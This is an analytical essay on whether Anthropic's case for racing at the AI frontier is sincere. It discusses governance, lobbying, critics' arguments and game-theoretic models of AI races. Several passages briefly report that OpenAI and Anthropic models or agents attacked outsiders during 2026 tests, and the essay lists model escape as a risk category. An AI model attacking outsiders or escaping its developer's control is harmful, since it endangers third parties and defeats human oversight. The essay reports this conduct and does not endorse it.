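Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that, according to The Decoder, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents within 15 days. Complying took little extra work for a company that already published its policies, but Anthropic did face political criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of "regulatory capture", which means getting rules written to suit oneself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. The accusation also fits the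 law poorly, since the law applies only to developers of highly capable models and exempts the small competitors that an incumbent would want to burden.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and called for government power to block dangerous models, following the example of aviation safety. Attacks followed, including one in August from the investor Gavin Baker, who accused him of feeding a backlash against data centres (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). However, an essay is easy to retreat from, and the draft bill proposed less than the essay did.

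The last two items on Amodei's list are weaker evidence. Detailed reports on a model's risks take a lot of staff time, but they also advertise how powerful the model is. The final item is a recent contribution of 5 per cent in stock to a public benefit fund. This may be an enormous sum, but its value depends on Anthropic's success, and giving it away doesn't delay anything.

### The withholding of Mythos

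Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, is the example that bears most directly on the race. Amodei says the company had the models in February 2026 and didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. He thinks that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that many companies secured their systems before such models were widely available.

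Part of the four-month wait would have happened anyway. Every developer tests a new model before releasing it, so not all of the time between February and Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos in April was a sacrifice. After the unveiling, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access any further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. From then on, a company that cared only about profit might also have waited.

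General release in June did not go smoothly either. The Council on Foreign Relations describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July. Those weeks cost Anthropic money, but they are not evidence of its motives because it had no choice.

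That leaves Anthropic's decision in April to give Mythos first to a small group of defenders, which came before the reported request from the White House. It does look like a costly signal, though a smaller one than four months suggests. The benefit was also temporary, because withholding a model only gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic itself was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

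The six-week training delay in November is in some ways a cleaner test, because no incident or government order forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 extra employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. These people would otherwise be building the next model, so the sacrifice is hard to fake. But investors didn't obviously mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had listed 11 days earlier, and WPXI gives no cause for the rise. If investors did like the delay, it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because caution may have cost the company little.

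### Whether investors turn a careful company against slowing down

A company that wants to be successful as well as careful needs a lot of outside money, and it will struggle to raise that money while loudly calling for everyone to stop until someone has shown that AI is safe. The objection is that the company will therefore learn to support slowing down only in general terms or at some later date, and will use its reputation for safety to oppose anything stricter. Lawmakers may listen to it more than to an openly commercial company, which would make the problem worse.

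There is some evidence for this. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei called for slower progress. It has since raised $81 billion from the public. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

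The leaked bill is stronger evidence, because it shows what the company asked for in private. Under the bill, a court could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill omits a fourth category that Amodei's June essay included, AI research done by AI, in which Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of tasks.

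In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi infers that Anthropic's policy team chose to protect the business at the expense of safety. He also quotes a kinder reading by Charlie Bullock, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" though weaker in key ways than one already before Congress. Bullock suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the power to shut models down if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it fairly. Anthropic had good reason for this distrust after the blacklist. That could explain the high threshold, but it doesn't explain well why the bill would override state laws, a part Cimino has promised to revise.

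Defenders of safety-focused developers reply that a rule binding every developer needn't hurt any one of them, so investors have no special reason to fear it. Large companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed them down. Anthropic has backed state laws that its critics also wanted, and Common Dreams, which is critical of the company, finds Amodei's November proposal more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The argument works for limits that don't change which companies are ahead, but less well for rules that would end the growth investors have paid for. Even a common rule affects companies differently, since those behind can use the time to catch up. I expect a publicly listed Anthropic to sincerely support rules that preserve its position and resist those that would end its growth, which is roughly what it has done.

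### How far OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same case

OpenAI made much of this argument before Anthropic existed. Its 2018 charter says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI puts less weight on leading by example. In June 2026, when Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, OpenAI said that governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

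OpenAI has also paused training, but it did so after its agents had attacked outsiders. A purely commercial company might well stop to find out what had gone wrong, so such a pause is weak evidence of a company's motives. The same is true of the pause Anthropic announced after its own models' intrusions. Fortune quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped the companies would act before losing control of anything next time.

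Google DeepMind makes the case less explicitly. Hassabis supported Amodei's September plan, according to Alberto. But Google was rich long before it built frontier models and has never given reducing AI risk as its reason for existing, so it has less need to justify being at the frontier.

The argument also gets weaker as more companies adopt it. If several developers believe that safety work is far more effective from first place, each has a reason to overtake the others, and only one can succeed. Several companies can act at once on the milder claim that a careful company near the front has some influence, but that claim gives Anthropic much less reason to be first.

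## The case that every frontier developer is compromised

The case for a careful company at the frontier assumes that the company will stay careful there. Many critics doubt this without thinking that anyone is lying. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, in which he wrote that neither company is acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a gamble that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack".

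A company that understands the danger could become compromised in several ways, which critics often conflate. Competition may make caution too great a disadvantage. The company's legal structure may be too weak to hold its leaders to their promises. Those leaders may talk themselves into going faster. Or the companies and people who hesitate may drop out, leaving the ones who don't. These explanations lead to different predictions, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

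### Incentives

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He was speaking after Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a dangerous model. Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Tegmark called Anthropic the most striking case because it had always talked the most about safety.

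Even a chief executive who cares only about safety has a reason to give way to customers, because a company that turns one down loses revenue, and without revenue it can't buy the chips that keep it at the frontier. Turning the customer down may not prevent the harm either. Hours after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for refusing to lift its limits on military use, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Amodei described a version of this pressure in a message about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, where he wrote that investors who might put in more money later gain "some soft power" over the company. His answer was to take what money he could get without making concessions, and to hold firm if investors asked for them.

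Anthropic's accounts show how strong the pressure has become. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the payments due within 12 months slightly exceed a year's revenue, and the total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its listing, so a delay of a few weeks wouldn't endanger it, but it can't meet the full commitments without growing a great deal. As Zvi reads the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the plan for that growth is to have AI do the work of building better AI,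 which is the step Coxon fears most. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

This mechanism would affect any developer that depends on outside money, whatever its leaders are like. It should affect Google somewhat less, since Google can pay for AI out of its other profits, but Google still competes for users and researchers. Hassabis has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions.

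Incentives don't always favour recklessness, though. In the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. This counts against Tegmark's claim, because it means that restraint sometimes benefits a company, but it also makes the refusal a weaker counterexample. A better one would be a developer that gave up a lasting advantage and got nothing in return. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is easy to make on the day a company raises $81 billion. The training delay later that month is some evidence that Anthropic meant it, but six weeks is short. If Anthropic extended the delay after a rival had overtaken it, Tegmark's "all" would be hard to defend.

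Tegmark also holds the companies responsible for the incentives they face. He says the race is their own fault because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, but instead stalled broad regulation for years. If he is right, a company can be under real pressure and still be to blame for that pressure.

### Governance that cannot bind

Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and tried to design a company that could resist it. The first part of the design is its status as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh profit against the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the 2026 prospectus describes balancing stockholders' financial interests, the interests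 of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit purpose. This latitude allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make them do so.

The second part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023. Its five trustees own no stock in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, is the chair, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, is another trustee. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In late 2023, it elected one of the five directors, and a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, even once it chose a majority of the board (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). That is still true under the prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trust can act only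 through the directors it chooses, so its power depends on whether those directors can outvote the others.

Formally they can, since the trust now elects four of the seven board seats. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a condition on the fourth seat.

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
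| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | Shareholders, with the seven founders holding 50.1% of the vote | Nobody |
| One | The trust nominates | A board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

So the trust can freely choose three directors, the founders in effect have three, and the founders can veto the appointment or removal of the director who breaks ties. To stop a training run that the founders favoured, the trust would need the vote of a director whom the founders had accepted. The founders can't install their own candidate in that seat either.

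Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls a majority of the board. The Standard reports in *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal control has therefore helped a founder get a say over the trust's own fourth director.

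Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, says the changes made before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed (DT Next's *Corporate experiment*). Zvi is less reassured because, on his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, with employees' votes roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The trust gets real control once enough founders have left, but he expects that to happen well after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

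The safety advocate Mikhail Samin had attacked the arrangement before the listing. His main complaint was that a board can't make a company follow its own rules if the leaders can rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient. He said that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive, and that even some people at Anthropic didn't know how much power the trust and the board had. He also claimed that people familiar with the leaders' thinking had told him that their decisions didn't depend on the letter of the company's safety policy. This would be damning, but his sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check the claim.

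Samin's worry about formal powers is better founded now than when he wrote. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a close reading of the company's earlier charter, concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the trust kept its special share, and that only the trust could give up that share. Anthropic did not create the founders' controlling share until autumn 2026.

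OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers may not be enough. In November 2023 its directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Two of the three directors who had voted against him and lost their fight then resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. That is comforting to anyone who fears chaos, but if directors can't suddenly remove a chief executive, they also can't suddenly stop him. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and its non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors. This is more formal power than Anthropic's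 trust has, but OpenAI's 2023 board also had the formal power it needed, and Altman still returned.

Weak governance does no harm as long as the leaders want to do the right thing, so this mechanism matters only in combination with another. It isn't unique to Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which has no such trust. The critics would have to reconsider if the trust's directors at Anthropic blocked a launch or training run that the founders wanted, and the decision held.

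Founder control also stops public shareholders from outvoting the founders and forcing Anthropic to speed up, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. This protects the company from one kind of pressure, but it relies very heavily on the judgement of the seven founders. At the offer price, each of them held shares worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would still leave each with about $4 billion from those shares.

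### Motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and left about two years later. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, accepts that the company began with a sincere premise and that Amodei has "an immense care for the world". He thinks the trouble starts with that premise. His argument runs roughly like this:

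1. People at Anthropic believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good.
2. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead is an altruistic thing to do.
3. It then becomes easier to justify a compromise on safety that keeps the company ahead, and harder to justify a precaution that might let it fall behind.
4. The justification depends on rivals being worse. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep distrusting them, because a kinder view of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to defend.
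5. People who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to ask whether their work does harm, so they are slow to notice any of this.

As evidence, Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites the removal of the unilateral pause commitment and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company doesn't keep business customers' exchanges with a model.

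He credits Anthropic with setting an important example on safety and openness, doing useful alignment research, helping lawmakers on regulation and doing a great deal to warn the public about the risks. He also praises its recent sacrifices in letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving researchers to safety work. Even so, he is no longer confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists. He believes that it sped up the race and that its hawkish attitude to China and to its competitors has hindered cooperation.

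Zarkesh's account is valuable because he watched the reasoning from inside, and it fits the drift in Anthropic's public statements from "near the frontier" to "you can't do safety from second place". But a more innocent explanation for the drift is that the situation changed, as models became powerful enough to be worth studying and rivals kept going regardless. Having a motive to believe something also doesn't show that the belief is false. For example, OpenAI might be reckless even though Anthropic's leaders would find it convenient to think so.

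Zarkesh's main example shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer is acting generously or in its own interest. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies guard closely. He calls this "a true olive branch", but admits that OpenAI may favour pacing the industry by this measure because the measure suits it. People will interpret the disclosure according to whether they already trust OpenAI, since the disclosure alone isn't enough to establish the company's motive. Someone who has resigned on principle also has personal reasons to prefer one interpretation.

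His theory does predict that Anthropic will find reasonable-sounding objections to any pacing rule that would make it lose its position, and that its staff won't be able to tell whether they believe those objections on the merits. If the company accepted a rule that was designed by a rival and made it give up a lead, that would be strong evidence against his theory. The November delay is weaker evidence of the same kind. When Zvi read the prospectus in October, he concluded that Anthropic would let in evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later it slowed down alone, though only for six weeks.

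Unlike the pressure of incentives, this mechanism depends on what a company's leaders think of themselves, so it hardly applies to a developer that never claimed to be more responsible than the others. It could easily apply to OpenAI, which Altman proposed partly so that someone other than Google would develop advanced AI first. Good character doesn't protect against it, because the mechanism gets stronger the more people care about doing good.

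### The claim that the "good guys" story licensed the industry

Zarkesh worries about how believing it is better affects Anthropic, but Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause on all frontier AI, is more worried about how that belief affects everyone else. Her *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed") argues that the story Amodei told to build his company "gave license to the entire scaling AI industry". The idea that safety research requires building powerful AI, she says, let idealistic young people do capabilities work with a clear conscience, and other developers then adopted the same excuse. She adds that many people feel unable to oppose an industry if one company in it seems decent, which makes regulation harder to win.

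Her best point is that Anthropic's defenders rely on what she calls selective counterfactuals. They compare a world where Anthropic builds frontier AI with one where somebody worse does, but seldom with one where the same people spend the same effort trying to stop anyone from building it. She also has a tactical reason for refusing to spare Anthropic. If campaigners brought down only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, Anthropic would win the race.

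The recruitment claim is plausible, and Zarkesh says belief in the founding premise was much of his motivation for joining. But "the entire industry" goes too far. DeepMind and OpenAI existed years before Anthropic, and Google and Meta had commercial reasons to build large models without anyone's moral permission. Elmore could reply that the story predates Anthropic, since Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter. Her claim about public opposition is harder to assess. Anthropic's reputation didn't keep Representative Casar from calling for a ban, but nobody can know how many other lawmakers would have joined him if every developer had looked equally bad.

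### Selection

Selection explains something the critics' arguments so far do not, which is why the frontier developers behave so similarly when their founders wanted such different things. If a company had paused for a year in 2024, nobody would be calling it a frontier developer now. The companies at the front are there because they kept going whenever they could have stopped, much as the careful team in the race models tends to lose when the teams are close in skill. This applies to any developer and doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind.

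A more sweeping version circulating among safety researchers is that a frontier developer will fund safety projects, publish policies and employ sincere people as long as this requires little sacrifice, but will bend or drop any of it that seriously slows capability work. One researcher who defends working at such companies replied that capability teams hate losing time but mind much less about giving up, say, 5 per cent of the company's computing power, which a safety team can do a huge amount with. A sceptic answered that this concedes the point, because safety work that never delays anything is exactly what one would expect if the claim were true.

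The test is therefore whether a developer ever gives up time for safety, and Anthropic did lose time through its November delay. There is also earlier evidence. While the Pentagon dispute was still undecided, the sweeping version's proponent wrote that their view of Anthropic would noticeably improve if the company lost the partnership, suffered badly for it, and remained at the frontier anyway. The administration did blacklist Anthropic, and nine months later the company is still at the frontier. The damage was smaller than people feared, partly because a judge voided the blacklist in August, but this is still quite good evidence against the claim that safety always gives way. It doesn't refute the milder claim that a company can hesitate only as much as its lead and its finances allow.

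Selection also affects who stays at a company. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complains with some justification that Sharma gave no specifics. Coxon and Zarkesh left later that year. If the people who object keep leaving, those who remain will object less, and a company can become less careful without any employee changing their views.

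These are only a few people, and Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Leike also went straight to Anthropic, and Coxon moved there from OpenAI before he gave up on both. So the filter may do more damage at the companies that worried people leave than at the one they tend to join. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean that few of its staff object, or that those who object think they can do more good by staying. Silence from former employees is also hard to interpret, because some of Anthropic's earlier severance agreements forbade people to criticise the company or even to mention that they had agreed not to. In July 2024, after the practice became public, a co-founder said that Anthropic was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

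Not all former employees are critics. Before the listing, investors sought out Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, but asked him little about its governance. He says in DT Next that the company will choose safety over making money, and he agrees with that choice.

Some employees who stay have thought about what would make them leave. One, who joined Anthropic in 2021, said that many of the factual claims in a long critique of the company were wrong and that he "would have quit and spoken out years ago otherwise". Before joining, he had listed things that would make him leave, and he added more as new issues came up. The list includes a severe or wilful violation of the responsible scaling policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the trust without a good replacement. He had also decided not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay.

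Writing such lines down before one has much to lose is a sensible defence against motivated reasoning. But he has published only a sample of his lines, and he didn't have time to rebut the disputed facts in detail, so readers can't judge those facts from his reply. Another commenter asked him what could count as a violation if rewriting the policy to remove its burdensome parts did not. The trust raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic has not abolished it, but the founders have gained a veto over its deciding seat. A line drawn at abolition doesn't catch gradual weakening, which is what Zarkesh's theory would predict.

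### Better than the others and still not good enough

Zvi thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Much of the disagreement between Anthropic's critics and its defenders goes away if both can be true. Coxon was asking whether anyone should be taking this gamble, and listing the ways Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI doesn't answer that question. Even if Anthropic is compromised, it doesn't follow that its staff should leave, since the same incentives would act on whoever replaced them.

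Anthropic could do something about two of the four mechanisms by itself. It could let the trust fill its fourth seat without the founders' consent, and it could let outsiders make the final decision where its own judgement is most suspect, such as on whether a rival's pacing proposal is fair. It can't do much alone about the other two, incentives and selection, because they act on the whole field, and a company that resists them for long enough stops being a frontier developer.

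## The case that the race framing is mistaken

Anthropic's defenders and many of its harshest critics agree that AI is a race, but disagree about whether a careful company should be in it. Other people think the description itself is wrong. They make three arguments, which are easy to confuse but don't depend on each other. The first is that going fast may not serve a developer's interests, even if its rivals are going fast. The second is that AI has no finish line, so a lead is worth less than politicians suppose. The third is that talking about a race may help start one.

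### Racing without being in a race

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about where their field is heading, has argued since 2022 that going faster may not be worthwhile. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with a simple arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is 10 units. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9, a player who is alone in not building loses 10, and if both build, each loses 1. Whatever the other player does, each is better off building, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

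She then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. In this game, which she calls the suicide race, neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does. She also considers a version in which building destroys everything half the time. If your opponent holds back, you do better to hold back too, because building alone now loses 1 on average. If your opponent builds, you do better to build, because that loses 6 on average and holding back loses 10. On her numbers, building is the better choice whatever your opponent does if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and the worse choice whatever your opponent does if it is above 90 per cent.

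AI companies say they are racing, and they hire and spend accordingly, which is the obvious objection to this view. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that they are racing but denies that their behaviour makes the situation a race. She imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get its horse inside before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the cities can't find out by watching their neighbours hurry.

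This matters to Grace because people use the race to justify putting others at great risk and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that racing really benefits the racer. Defenders of the framing can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a rival who wrongly expects to gain from racing will still build, and that in Grace's fifty-fifty game the best response to a builder is to build, whatever its reasons. Still, better information might change a mistaken rival's mind, whereas it would only encourage a rival that really gains from racing.

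Grace also doubts that rivals are as committed to racing as the framing implies. She points out that countries have chosen not to pursue some valuable technologies, even without an explicit agreement. Genetic modification of people could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Restraint is harder with AI because companies already earn tens of billions of dollars from it, but her examples count against the idea that countries will build anything that might give them an edge.

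### How much depends on the risk

In Grace's games, the chance of disaster is the same whether one player builds or two. In reality, a second racer probably adds danger because both have less time for safety work. The following example uses made-up numbers and includes this added danger. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.75. If both race, each wins half the time.

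| Risk of catastrophe | Rival holds back | Rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with one racer, 20% with two | Race 0.90, hold back 0.75 | Race 0.60, hold back 0.45 | Always race |
| 30% with one racer, 40% with two | Race 0.70, hold back 0.75 | Race 0.45, hold back 0.35 | Do what the rival does |
| 30% with one racer, 60% with two | Race 0.70, hold back 0.75 | Race 0.30, hold back 0.35 | Always hold back |

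The 0.60 in the top row, for example, is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by 0.75, the average of the payoffs for winning and losing. At these low risks, both developers race and get 0.60 each, though they would get 0.75 each if both held back. People usually mean this trap when they call AI a race. In the middle row, two developers who trust each other can both hold back, and neither gains by racing while the other holds back. In the bottom row, neither has any reason to race.

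Winning and losing each have the same value in every row, and only the risk changes. Given these values, someone who says that slowing down always means losing is assuming that the risk is fairly low. Some leaders may well believe that. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is compatible with the top row, where the developer does better by racing.

Racing needn't benefit anyone but the racers. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a lot to their researchers and investors. For someone who doesn't mind who wins, every safe outcome is worth 1, and racing only adds risk (leaving aside the benefits of having AI sooner). She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting could break the ice, but thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to go.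 His reasoning is uncomfortably close to the argument for a safety-focused developer.

Racing can still be a developer's better option when the risk of catastrophe is high, however. Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if the risk is below 25 per cent, but joining a rival who is already racing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by less than a third. If a rival racing alone carries a 90 per cent risk and a second racer raises it to 92 per cent, the second developer's expected payoff is 0.06 if it joins and 0.05 if it doesn't. Racing can therefore be consistent with thinking the odds are terrible, provided the developer believes that its rivals won't stop and that its own entry adds little danger, but both beliefs deserve more scrutiny than they usually get.

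A developer might also expect to be able to contain a dangerous system and study it before releasing it. Warnings could then make the developer hurry, because it would want to know how worried to be about its rivals' systems. This reasoning looked weaker after models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders during tests in 2026.

Grace's 2022 post also models a case where racing seems clearly right. In it, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival has put everything into capabilities, and committing fully to safety would cut your chance of being first from 50 per cent to zero. Under her assumptions, you should still put everything into safety if your safety work is half as useful to the rival as it is to you, because a reasonably safe victory by the rival is worth more than an unsafe one of your own. The result depends heavily on how much safety work carries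 over, and she doesn't claim to know the real figure. But it gives a reason to doubt that a careful developer has to win to do any good.

### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) question whether there is anything to win. They object to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which promises that America will win the AI race as it won the space race. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no such endpoint and is an ongoing competition in which a lead brings only modest and temporary rewards.

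They also argue that leaders help their followers advance. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model too. Companies can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

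These examples show that followers catch up quickly, but they don't all show that followers needed the leader to do so. Researchers had long suspected that using more computation when a model answers would help, so DeepSeek might have made the same advance without a leader to follow.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson, who give these examples, think AI is different because its advances spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs, whereas those technologies depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. But AI increasingly depends on industrial capacity too, as Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments suggest. The American lead over China in AI has been less durable than the lead in stealth aircraft and seldom exceeds a year, but Chinese developers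 haven't closed it.

Recursive self-improvement could change this if an AI that improves itself pulls far ahead of all others. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But a follower that stays six months behind may still be in danger if six months of very fast progress is enough for the leader to disable it.

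Arbel and Tokson say the only lasting way to win a military race is to use the lead to conquer the competitor, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They argue that if politicians mean this by winning, they should say so and let voters decide whether they want it. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could bring enormous advantages, but they say that building it before anyone can align it would be extraordinarily reckless. So for superintelligence, where the race most plausibly has a finish line, they rely instead on an argument about risk like Grace's.

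The lack of a finish line also does little to relieve the pressure on companies. Anthropic has to pay for its chips whether or not any company can win permanently, and it can lose customers to a competitor just as a restaurant can lose all of its customers to the one next door.

### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the story of an AI race carries risks separate from those of a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their warning and adds that the rhetoric leads people to treat ethical considerations as impediments. Arbel and Tokson describe how the race framing could reinforce itself. One country invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees the investment as a threat and responds, and the response looks like proof that the race was real.

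Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects evidence that companies have found the race story useful. According to the New Yorker, Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. Opponents of SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties said America had to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing a critical asset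 for American AI companies because it brings them the patronage of their own government and possibly others.

The story could still be true. A company can profit from a true claim, and Transformer allows that some of the people who repeat it have legitimate concerns. People who feared AI also helped to build the case for racing to develop it, alongside commercial lobbyists. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a worry about China in particular, which led to the chip export controls of October 2022. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, also funded two of the research organisations that shaped American thinking in this period. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its own main funder.)

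The evidence that the rhetoric changes Chinese behaviour is weaker. When the AI Action Plan came out in 2025, an American researcher was at a conference in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes a plausible way for the harm to happen.

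Kerry McInerney also argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the framing draws on old racial ideas. She traces it to the notion of a clash of civilisations, in which China and the West are opposites by nature, and to older European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. Americans who see China this way are likely to find cooperation implausible before looking at what China is doing. Her argument helps explain why the framing is so persuasive, but it does not establish what the Chinese government intends.

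### Two races without an opponent

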